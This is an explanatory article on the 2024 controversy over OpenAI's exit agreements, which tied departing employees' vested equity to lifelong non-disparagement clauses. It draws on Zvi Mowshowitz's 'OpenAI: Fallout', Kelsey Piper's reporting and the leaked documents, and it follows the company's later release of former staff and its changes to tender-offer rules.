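# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Fallout" and the OpenAI equity clawback scandal

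## OpenAI's exit agreements and how they became public

*OpenAI: Fallout*, a post of 28 May 2024 by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, is about the exit agreements that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave to departing employees. They had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper had exposed the practice eleven days earlier in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, and by the time the post appeared OpenAI had apologised and begun to release people from the promise. Mowshowitz argued that the episode was worse than first reported, that the company's repairs were necessary but not sufficient, and that people should stop taking OpenAI's statements on trust.

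### How OpenAI paid its staff

Technology companies often pay people partly in equity, a share in the company. Employees earn it gradually under a schedule in their contract, and equity they have already earned is called "vested". Many schedules begin with a "cliff", a minimum period before any equity vests. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that a researcher named Coxon quit Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, after four months and left with none of its stock, because staff there must stay for six. Losing unvested equity is normal. In a clawback, however, the company takes back or cancels equity that has already vested.

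In 2024 OpenAI's staff equity consisted of profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits rather than ordinary stock. OpenAI has since reorganised, and *The truth Elon left out* describes it as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit. According to a thread by Piper, which Mowshowitz reproduced in an earlier post, *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), many employees got more of their pay from PPUs than from salary. They could sell the units only at tender offers, the sale rounds that a private company arranges for its own shareholders, and OpenAI decided who could take part. A former employee might therefore hold a million dollars in vested units and be unable to turn them into cash. Holding wealth on paper still worries people who have left. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher with about $700,000 of equity, told Fortune in *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) that it was a "huge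 proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would become of it.

The exit papers used some standard legal tools. In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep specified information secret, which companies can use to protect trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise, even when the criticism is true and rests on public information. Companies buy such promises, usually with severance pay. The payment matters legally because a promise is generally binding only if each side gives something of value, known as consideration.

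### From the joining papers to the exit agreement

The trouble began with a short clause in the papers that new staff signed when they received their PPUs. Employees who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims" against the partnership that issued the units, or their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The clause concerned vested equity, since a separate one already returned unvested units to OpenAI. None of the people Piper spoke to had given the clause much thought, and even a careful reader would probably have expected the release to be a plain waiver of legal claims.

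Departing employees received a long contract that OpenAI called a general release. Besides the waiver, it contained an arbitration clause, a ban on soliciting OpenAI's staff, a "non-interference" clause, a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause. The non-disparagement clause had no end date and covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Piper's example of a possible breach was telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no cap.

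These extracts appear in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose compilers tried to work out which former staff had signed. The compilers at first thought the non-interference clause prohibited anything that might hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that it only stopped people from stealing business relationships, and the compilers conceded that he might be right. The clause lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors, which seems to fit his reading better, though neither reading changes the ban on criticism.

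The confidentiality clause required signers to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", and Piper reported that even acknowledging that the NDA existed was a violation. Current employees therefore could not learn from former ones what the innocent-looking line in their joining papers would lead to.

Departing employees risked losing all their vested units if they refused to sign the exit agreement, or if they signed it and later broke its terms. Those who signed and complied were still under pressure, because OpenAI could exclude them from the tender offers.

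When the story broke, some people called this ordinary corporate practice, and parts of it were. One engineer quoted in *Exodus* said every company he had worked for put a non-disparagement clause in the offer letter. Piper replied that putting the clause in the offer letter, where a candidate can read it and turn down the job, is more common and more ethical than introducing it at departure in exchange for pay already earned. She found no similar policy at the other leading AI labs, and TikTok was the only other major company she found doing something like it.

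### Why the silence misled outsiders

By the compilers' count, more than 500 former OpenAI staff may have signed the agreement. Several had moved into AI policy or safety testing, where people listened to their opinions of the company. Hardly any of them criticised it in public, so it was natural to infer that they had little to complain about. The agreement allowed them to praise OpenAI but legally barred them from criticising it, and outsiders who heard the praise had no way of knowing this.

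One observer, quoted in *Exodus*, reasoned that cryptic resignations were incompatible with real alarm, because researchers who expected a disaster would simply break their NDAs. Mowshowitz agreed that someone who believed a specific development was about to destroy humanity would presumably speak despite an NDA. But most of the worried leavers, he argued, feared that OpenAI would handle powerful AI irresponsibly at some unknown date, so there was never an obvious day on which to risk everything. He could think of only one former employee who had openly accused OpenAI of outright lying, Geoffrey Irving, who later told the *Canaries* compilers that he had never signed. This fits Mowshowitz's argument, though it is only one case.

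A commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries*, who had signed the agreement and later worked with the model-testing organisation METR, wrote that they had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism and had never imagined that OpenAI might take the equity. They said they were discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality duties, the informal ways a laboratory can make life harder for its critics, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. The exit agreement therefore explains some of the silence, but how much is unknown.

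### From the board's revolt to Altman's apology

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, helped lead the move but reversed himself once most of the staff were ready to quit, according to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*. Altman returned within days, and most of the board resigned.

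Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI gave him the usual choice of signing the exit papers or losing his equity. In a statement Mowshowitz printed in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Kokotajlo recalled that he and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical.

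Kokotajlo put the equity at "about 85% of my family's net worth at least" in a LessWrong reply to a user called simeon_c, who had suggested that donors compensate him. He confirmed that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family kept. He later valued the units at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts them at about $2 million. At the lower figure, the family would have had around $300,000 left. He retained the right to criticise OpenAI later, though he did not yet know what he wanted to say and was still under the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

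Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired that same month, also refused to sign the exit papers, giving up equity worth nearly $1 million. His refusal took courage too, but his equity had not yet vested, so OpenAI was offering him something new for his signature, whereas it offered Kokotajlo only what he already owned.

On Tuesday 14 May, Sutskever and Jan Leike announced that they were leaving. Together they led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. In his farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote only "I resigned." Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist the two had recruited to the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had been a shock. On Friday 17 May, Leike explained why he had left, writing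 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Piper's article appeared the same day. She had seen the exit agreement and described the lifetime ban on criticism, the clause that kept the ban secret and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI had not answered her questions before publication. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

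Altman responded on Saturday 18 May in a social media post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement: "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the old exit documents contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said that it should never have been in any document or communication. He took the blame, called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Documents that Piper published the following week bear on whether he knew. He wrote that a team had already been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who had signed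 and was worried could contact him, "and we'll fix that too".

That last offer was a poor remedy because it asked former employees to write to Altman one at a time, and many of those Piper had spoken to were more afraid of him than of losing money. His statement also left out the tender offers. It raised a legal question too. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked at the time what OpenAI had given leavers in return for their silence if they were always going to keep their equity. Without consideration, the old agreements might not be binding, though few people would want to pay for a court case to find out.

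### Had everyone signed?

Mowshowitz gave little weight to Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. He wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, so the company had never needed to carry out its threat. He repeated in *Fallout* that everyone had signed, but this claim goes back to one unnamed person close to the company, who told Piper only that they did not know of anyone who had refused.

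The claim is not true of all former staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* records that Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were not subject to the agreement, either because they did not sign it or because OpenAI never offered it to them. Irving, Chris Painter, Remco Zwetsloot and former board member Holden Karnofsky reported not signing. The list also includes Gretchen Krueger, but she resigned in May 2024, after Kokotajlo.

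However, few of these look like refusals under pressure. Zwetsloot left in 2018, and according to a former employee from the company's non-profit years, the threat to equity applied only to staff from 2019 onwards. OpenAI never offered Irving the agreement, which Piper took as a sign that the company did not impose it uniformly. The claim still holds in a narrower form, since Kokotajlo is the first person known to have refused the agreement with vested equity at stake. O'Keefe, who left only months before the scandal, is the most likely exception, but the list does not show whether he refused the agreement or was never offered it.

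### What *Exodus* asked of OpenAI

Mowshowitz published *Exodus* on 20 May, two days after Altman's statement, and treated the departures and the exit agreements as connected. He counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, several of them senior, and noted that the Superalignment team had numbered only about 20. He allowed that the exits of Sutskever and Leike, taken alone, might be personal fallout from the fight over Altman. But seven departures by people who had a lot to lose by leaving looked to him like a judgment against the company. He suspected Altman of pushing out those who worked on long-term safety, and he gave weight to Leike's complaint that the team had struggled to get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised.

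Some of his evidence for this was weak. He asked three chatbots to rank the most important safety researchers in OpenAI's history and found that over 70% of those named had left, but several, including Dario Amodei, had left years earlier. The seven recent exits are better evidence, although OpenAI had fired two of the seven, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks.

Mowshowitz did not object to secrecy itself, and he drew on a distinction made by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this view, a company trying to build AGI should guard its technical secrets very tightly, and it would be good if OpenAI was unusually strict about that. But allowing people to praise the company while permanently barring them from criticising it protects no secrets and deceives the public. The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, because much of what a former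 employee might criticise is something they saw at work, which ordinary confidentiality terms already cover.

*Exodus* ends its discussion of the agreements with what OpenAI had to do as a first step, before it could start to rebuild trust:

1. Replace the release of claims with a standard one, including for people who had already signed.
2. Return Kokotajlo's vested equity in exchange for that standard release.
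3. Release all current and former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, without conditions.
4. Change every NDA so that the signer could at least acknowledge that it existed.
5. Promise everyone, in writing, an unconditional right to sell in all future tender offers.

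## What the leaked documents showed about who knew

On 22 May 2024, four days after Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity, Piper published a second article in Vox, with key documents attached. Sources had leaked hundreds of pages of documents to her. Several senior OpenAI executives, including Altman, had signed them.

### The three documents

OpenAI sent departing employees a letter about leaving the company. In one packet, sent to someone who had resigned (OpenAI, 2024), the letter covers final pay, health insurance and the return of laptops and key cards. Partway through, it says that anyone with vested units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter, and Jason Kwon countersigned it as general counsel, the company's top lawyer. By the time Piper published, Kwon was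 chief strategy officer and Yoon had left.

The second document was the general release, which contained the ban on criticism. In return, it offered only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the leaving date. In *Fallout*, Mowshowitz drily thanked OpenAI for its honesty in not bothering with a token payment. If the employee later broke the agreement, OpenAI was entitled to recover whatever it had given them in return, including equity, plus its legal costs. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement.

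The third document was the incorporation paperwork of the holding company that handles OpenAI's staff equity. Piper found it because OpenAI had cited it to a former employee as the source of its authority. It contained the same 60-day condition as the joining papers. It also let the company cut the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and decide who took part in tender offers. The papers were dated 10 April 2023 and had three signatures, all Altman's.

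### Seven days to sign

The contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a representative said the company was "just doing things by the book" and warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

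Employees who signed the release in OpenAI's 2024 packet confirmed that someone had advised them to consult a lawyer and that they were acting "without any duress or undue influence". The confidentiality clause allowed them to show the terms to a lawyer. Even an employee who signed in a hurry was therefore certifying that nobody had rushed them, which would have helped OpenAI in any later dispute.

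Mowshowitz writes that the seven-day limit was a bluff, because OpenAI always gave more time when people pushed back. Only a handful of cases are on record, so "always" may be too strong. An employee with a week to decide and perhaps millions of dollars at stake also could not have known that the deadline was flexible. Most employees signed. One man refused the first version and found a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent him new papers, threatening instead that he would be unable to sell his units. Kokotajlo recalled, in the statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, that OpenAI had made the original threat clear both in its exchanges with him and on paper.

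### Was it standard practice?

Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about the "by the book" claim. One, California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, said that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

A lawyer who writes employment agreements contacted Mowshowitz, before learning of Piper's article, to argue that OpenAI had mostly followed standard practice. The lawyer said that people who accept equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that it would be surprising if Anthropic did not use one too. In the lawyer's view, anyone who signs such papers without legal advice has only themselves to blame for the terms. But the lawyer thought it was unfair to turn a "release of claims" into a lifetime ban on criticism, and called a seven-day deadline highly unusual and wrong. The lawyer said 21 days would have been more normal and would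 have left time to get legal advice.

Those two concessions cover most of what people were angry about. They also weaken the argument that employees should have taken legal advice when they joined. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* points out that a lifetime ban on criticism is not a standard part of a general release, so a lawyer reading the joining papers would have had little reason to expect one. A very thorough lawyer might have asked to see the release form itself, but few people hire a lawyer to check what they will have to sign when they leave.

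The guess about Anthropic was partly right. In mid-2024 Habryka wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said it had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive. He knew of no case where Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad. An Anthropic employee replied that their own contract had no such terms. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, because they would not see the agreement until they left.

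Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then replied on the company's behalf that it had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and was now removing them. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, although some of the old agreements had been unclear about this, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

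OpenAI's threat to claw back equity was considerably more coercive than offering severance in exchange for silence, because an employee who turns down severance keeps everything they have earned. The two practices differ less in secrecy, since the silence misleads outsiders just as badly in both cases.

### When OpenAI noticed the problem

OpenAI's statements leave it unclear when the company discovered the clause. Kwon told employees, in a message that leaked to Vox, that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", which would mean around the second half of April 2024. According to *Fallout*, OpenAI said it noticed the problem in February and began updating the papers in April. Both could be true if somebody spotted the clause in February and nobody dealt with it for two months, but nothing in Kwon's message suggests this.

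The date matters because Piper had exit papers from as late as 29 April, signed by Lightcap, that still contained this kind of language. If OpenAI found the problem in mid-April, it was a week or two late in changing a form, which is careless but not sinister. But if it found the problem in February, it kept making the threat for more than two months after learning it was wrong. Mowshowitz assumed the February date and argued that two months was more than enough time to stop the pressure and reassure people, and probably to rewrite the documents. He also noted how quickly the "clarifications" came once Piper had published.

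Even if the April date is right, OpenAI could have emailed people who had recently left to tell them their equity was safe while its lawyers worked on the new wording. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign that month may have drawn attention to the clause, though that is a guess.

### What the signatures prove

Mowshowitz thought it "highly implausible at best" that management had been unaware of all this until February. He based this partly on the signatures and partly on how strange the clause was. A busy executive might overlook routine wording added by lawyers, but a power to cancel pay that staff have already earned is not routine, and somebody had to decide to put it into both the corporate papers and the exit agreements. *Fallout* also argues that Altman could not possibly have believed former employees were all signing away their right to criticise OpenAI and getting nothing in return. This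 is a good point if Altman knew that they were all signing, but his signature on the incorporation papers does not show that he did.

Lightcap's signature is the most damaging, because the agreement he signed contained both the ban on criticism and the statement that vested equity was the payment for it. He could have missed the connection only if he hadn't read the first page. The letter Kwon signed mentioned only a "release of claims", but it plainly stated the threat to vested units, and he was the company's top lawyer. Kwon accepted some blame, telling staff it was "on me" that the provision had lasted so long.

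Altman's signature proves that he formally approved a power to cancel vested equity, but not that he had read the clause. It is even weaker evidence that he knew about the ban on criticism, because the clauses Piper described in the incorporation papers refer to a "general release" without saying what it would contain. Altman could have known about the clawback without knowing that it was used to keep former employees from criticizing the company.

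The executives may have known about the provisions, but a signature alone cannot establish that, and press coverage did not always observe this limit. Piper wrote that the documents "complicate" the executives' claims, and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed such papers without realising what was happening. Business Insider reported that her article questioned Altman's denial. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further, saying that the documents "suggest Altman did know". According to The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Claims Ignorance on Equity Clawbacks But Data Says Otherwise*, users of X attached a note to Altman's apology asserting that he and other leaders were "very much aware" of the provisions.

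The simplest defence of Altman is that chief executives sign many documents they have not read, often relying on a lawyer's summary. Kwon's remark about 2019 supports this defence. The exit letter cites an "Amended and Restated" agreement for the holding company, dated 2023, which is probably the document Altman signed. If so, he may have been approving a revised version of an existing agreement, and the clause might not have stood out as new. But somebody must still have approved it for the first time in 2019. Piper asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. An innocent explanation would have been easy to give, but OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon sent an apology for the distress the company had caused.

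Mowshowitz quoted Paul Crowley, who had come across a different defence, that Altman cannot have known about the contract terms. According to this defence, the terms were so bad that discovery and public outcry were practically inevitable, and a strategist as clever as Altman would never have taken that risk. Mowshowitz replied that he had learned to give very little weight to claims that a smart person would never do something stupid. The defence also assumes that discovery was inevitable, which is doubtful because the practice stayed out of the news for about five years.

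### Later evidence about Altman

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in the exit agreements, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. According to Futurism, Altman had told an all-hands meeting that he knew nothing of the clause, and the Vox documents came out right afterwards.

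Markov is therefore a useful witness to what Altman told his staff, but his view of what Altman knew seems to be the same inference everyone else drew from the same signatures. His motives are mixed. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. The judge rejected the brief without deciding whether Markov was right. According to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, the judge did so because the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues.

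After the documents appeared, Altman conceded at a staff meeting that the problem was broader and older than the leadership had first claimed, according to a summary of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company. He was admitting that OpenAI's early account was wrong, but his concession doesn't establish when he found out. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati answered "not always" to a question about his candour, Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reported. Her testimony concerned his honesty with her in general.

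Altman probably did know that OpenAI had given itself the power to cancel vested equity. He signed off on it three times, and the company did not explain how he could have missed it when it had the chance. It is much less clear whether he knew how his staff were using that power on people who were leaving.

### Blunder or strategy

Mowshowitz was less sure than many people that the policy was a blunder, bringing a lot of bad publicity for very little gain. A company with a reputation for vindictiveness often gets its way without explicit threats, because people avoid crossing it. A hold over former insiders is also very valuable, since outsiders look to them for evidence, and it is more valuable still if nobody can see it. Most companies that use such agreements are never exposed. He suggested that the strategy would probably still be working if not for Kokotajlo.

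This seems an accurate description of the results, since so few former staff had spoken out. The contract could keep people quiet whether or not it would have survived in court, as long as they thought it might be enforced. One former employee commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries* that, according to legal advice they received after signing, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

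Two of the benefits Mowshowitz listed conflict, though. A fearsome reputation deters people only if they have heard about it, and OpenAI kept the agreements so secret that current employees knew of nothing to fear until they were leaving. The resulting silence also may not have been planned. A lawyer could have drafted the most protective terms possible, and a personnel department could have sent them to everyone, without anyone thinking about public debate.

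The best evidence of deliberate intent is how OpenAI responded when a former employee found a lawyer. It switched to a different threat instead of defending the legality of the first, so someone was thinking hard about how to get his signature. Piper could not establish who had authorised the change.

Mowshowitz took the idea furthest in discussing the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. If former employees had been free to speak, he argued, they could have described how Altman had not been candid, and the board might have been able to remove him without destroying the company. That is possible, but the exit agreements did not bind current staff, whose threat to leave defeated the board. Some former employees also did speak during the crisis, in a letter publicised by Musk that accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of deceit, according to the summary of *Empire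 of AI*. The directors would not reveal their own evidence for fear of exposing their sources, and that probably hurt them more than former employees' silence did.

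## OpenAI's release of former employees and its limits

On 22 May 2024, the day Piper's second article appeared, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The next day, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

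This largely met two of the five demands that Mowshowitz had made in *Exodus*. Kokotajlo kept his units without signing even the standard release that Mowshowitz had thought a fair exchange for them. His lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, later described the equity as restored, though OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's. The company also freed most signers from the ban on criticism, but not those whose agreements made the ban mutual.

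OpenAI only partly met the demand for a standard release. Employees who left in future would get exit papers without the non-disparagement clause, but those who had already signed received an email rather than a new contract. The company made no general promise that people could discuss the old agreements, and it did not promise that everyone could sell in future tender offers.

### Was the release binding?

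Mowshowitz doubted in *Fallout* that the email had legal force, because former employees had given nothing in return for it and he was not sure its author had the authority to make such a promise. The contract gives him some support, since OpenAI's 2024 release could be amended only in "a writing signed by the Parties", and the former employees had signed nothing new. But the same clause treats waivers separately from amendments, and a company can generally give up its own rights without the other side's signature. Courts can also hold a company to a promise that somebody has reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing in return. A former employee who criticised OpenAI after receiving the email would have had a good defence.

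The original agreement was probably legally weak anyway, because letting people keep what they already own is not normally consideration. OpenAI could have answered that employees never fully owned the units, since the papers they signed when they joined required a general release.

A lawyer cited in *Fallout* argued that contract law does not permit surprise terms. A contract needs a "meeting of the minds", and agreeing to give up legal claims does not mean agreeing to permanent silence. OpenAI would have had a stronger case if the joining papers had defined "general release" unusually broadly, or if it had offered something extra at departure, such as a mutual promise not to disparage. The leaked release offered nothing extra, and the email of 23 May strengthened Habryka's question about what leavers had received for their silence.

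This objection is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would have struggled to enforce the agreement even if the email was not binding. Former employees still had good reason to avoid a legal dispute, since the contract required private arbitration and made the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the agreements, and companies can change their minds. He was right about the wording of some of the emails. William Saunders, a former employee, quoted one that read OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". But Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received one that read OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Mowshowitz was therefore overgeneralising when he wrote in June that OpenAI had merely stated an intention.

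Schlatter's version was a real release, but it left in place the clause that kept the agreement secret. Saunders's version covered the whole agreement, including that clause, with a weaker promise.

### Could OpenAI still withhold the money?

The post's strongest objection was about tender offers. OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units, but it still decided who could sell them. It told departing employees in their exit papers that taking part in tender offers depended on complying with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

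When Piper asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz pointed out that this left open whether the price depended on what they had signed. In June the company told CNBC that people had received offers regardless of what they "signed at departure". This addressed his point, but only for "eligible" employees and past offers.

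Former employees also sold on worse terms than current employees, even when the price was the same. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees usually sold months later, and those who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said it kept competitors' staff apart because the law required it to share information with everyone in the same tender, and it had previously disclosed unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the lower limit for people who had not joined a competitor. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was playing hardball but was far from the only private company to do so.

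OpenAI had also kept the power to buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" at any time. Each time employees received units, they had to send the IRS a document listing the grant's fair market value as $0, so some asked whether OpenAI could take their equity for nothing. The company replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. Mowshowitz noted that this was not a promise never to do so.

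A forced purchase at $0 seems unlikely to have survived a legal challenge. The value reported when OpenAI granted the units need not be their value years later, when investors were paying millions of dollars for them. Mowshowitz said he would quite like to see the company try. A more realistic danger was a forced sale at a fair price, which would make the former employee miss any later rise in value.

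Suppose an engineer left OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $3 million at the latest tender price. The table compares the company's power over her before the email, after it, and after OpenAI changed its rules in June.

| OpenAI's power | Before the email | After the email | After the June changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel her units | She loses $3 million if she refuses to sign | She keeps her units | She keeps her units |
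| Exclude her from tenders | She gets no cash if excluded, and at most $2 million per round if admitted | No change | She has the same limit as current staff, so a $10 million limit would let her sell everything |
| Force her to sell | She gets $3 million at the tender price, or nothing at $0 | No change | OpenAI says it will not do this |

The email therefore protected her ownership of the units but did not guarantee her any cash. Even if OpenAI let her into the next tender, she would have had to hold $1 million worth of her units until another round, probably about a year later. A current employee with the same holding could have sold all of it at once.

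OpenAI dealt with much of this the following month. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former staff would have the same sales limit and that people working for competitors could join the official tenders. OpenAI also said it would not enforce any clause forcing a sale at fair market value, and would rewrite its documents accordingly. Current staff would still have priority if sellers offered more shares than investors wanted. CNBC did not report an unconditional right to sell, which *Exodus* had asked for, or a promise never to exclude anyone for criticising the company, which Piper had wanted.

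Mowshowitz still objected that nobody had taken responsibility. This is only half right, since Altman and Kwon had both said the problem was "on me". But they accepted blame for failing to notice the clause, not for the company's use of it to pressure people. OpenAI's apology in Quartz had the same weakness, since the company said it was sorry "that we're only changing this language now". One employee who resigned in June wrote in an internal channel that, after hearing the leadership's responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

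### Who was actually released?

One early reader of *Fallout* suspected that OpenAI had emailed only some former employees and left out prominent safety researchers. Outsiders could not easily rule this out, because the agreement forbade anyone still bound by it from saying so. Bloomberg had also written that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, rather than all of them.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raises the same worry. Of the more than 500 people who might have signed, it finds only five who had publicly reported being released. It borrows the idea of a "warrant canary", a notice that a company has never received a secret government demand for data, which the company takes down if one arrives. The paper asks former OpenAI staff who are free to speak to say so. The more people who do, the more strongly the others' silence would suggest that they are not free to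 speak.

But five is a poor estimate of how many people OpenAI had released. Schlatter said he wanted to announce his release when the email arrived, but realised he was still barred from acknowledging that the non-disparagement agreement had existed. He asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission and got it. He added that he might have been unusually cautious, but that others could have been silent for the same reason. Hilton, who had also been under an agreement until recently, suggested that many people don't want to be part of a public controversy, and that those with no wish to criticise their old employer may not see their release as important news.

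Piper had much better evidence. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had released them, and many others said the same. She saw nothing these people had in common that would have let OpenAI select them and leave most others bound. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual clauses. People who had signed earlier did not always get the email, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

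Her contacts were people willing to talk to a journalist, so they were not a random sample. But OpenAI would have had the most reason to keep such people silent, which makes a selective release look less likely. It seems safe to conclude that the release was wide.

People with mutual clauses are a small but important exception. Piper said they included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Unlike the standard agreement, these clauses also bind OpenAI, but they could still affect what the head of a rival laboratory says about it.

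The compilers were also troubled by the silence of people in government, including Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released them from any agreement they might have signed.

Beth Barnes, the METR researcher who had signed the agreement, thought ordinary confidentiality duties discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did. OpenAI's exit agreement supports her point, because it defined confidential information to include the company's "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", and releasing employees from the non-disparagement clause did not change that definition.

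Barnes's own experience is less useful as a guide to how much the money mattered, because she had sold all her equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest and OpenAI could no longer threaten it. Another former employee, who still had units, wrote to the company in late May that he needed more answers before he could "feel safe from retaliation". Barnes is probably right that confidentiality restricts more of what former staff can say. But for people with most of their savings in OpenAI, the fear of losing money was a separate reason to say nothing, even about matters already public.

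### Selling OpenAI equity since 2024

The new rules had their first large test in December 2024, when SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Fortune (2024) reported that each eligible holder could sell up to $10 million, five times the old limit for former employees. Sellers had to have received their stock more than two years earlier, and current staff had priority if there were too many sellers. The terms were close to what OpenAI had promised in June.

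Later sales were much larger. In October 2025 about 600 people sold stock at a $500 billion valuation, and up to 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years and paid out more than $9 billion to employees. Two months later the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

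These sales count against Mowshowitz's gloomier claims about the equity. In June 2024 he compared OpenAI's units to a "memecoin", valuable only because others would pay for them. He thought holders would probably never receive a share of profits, which the company's structure also capped. OpenAI has since dropped the caps. In the reorganisation that Mowshowitz attacked in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the non-profit received 26% of the equity and a warrant that could bring it more. He complained that the public had lost out to private investors, but employees with equity also stood to gain.

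A forced sale could also have been costly, even at a fair price, because OpenAI's valuation rose from a little over $80 billion in mid-2024 to about ten times that by August 2026. If the invented engineer's units had risen in line with it, her $3 million would have become roughly $30 million, before allowing for dilution by new shares.

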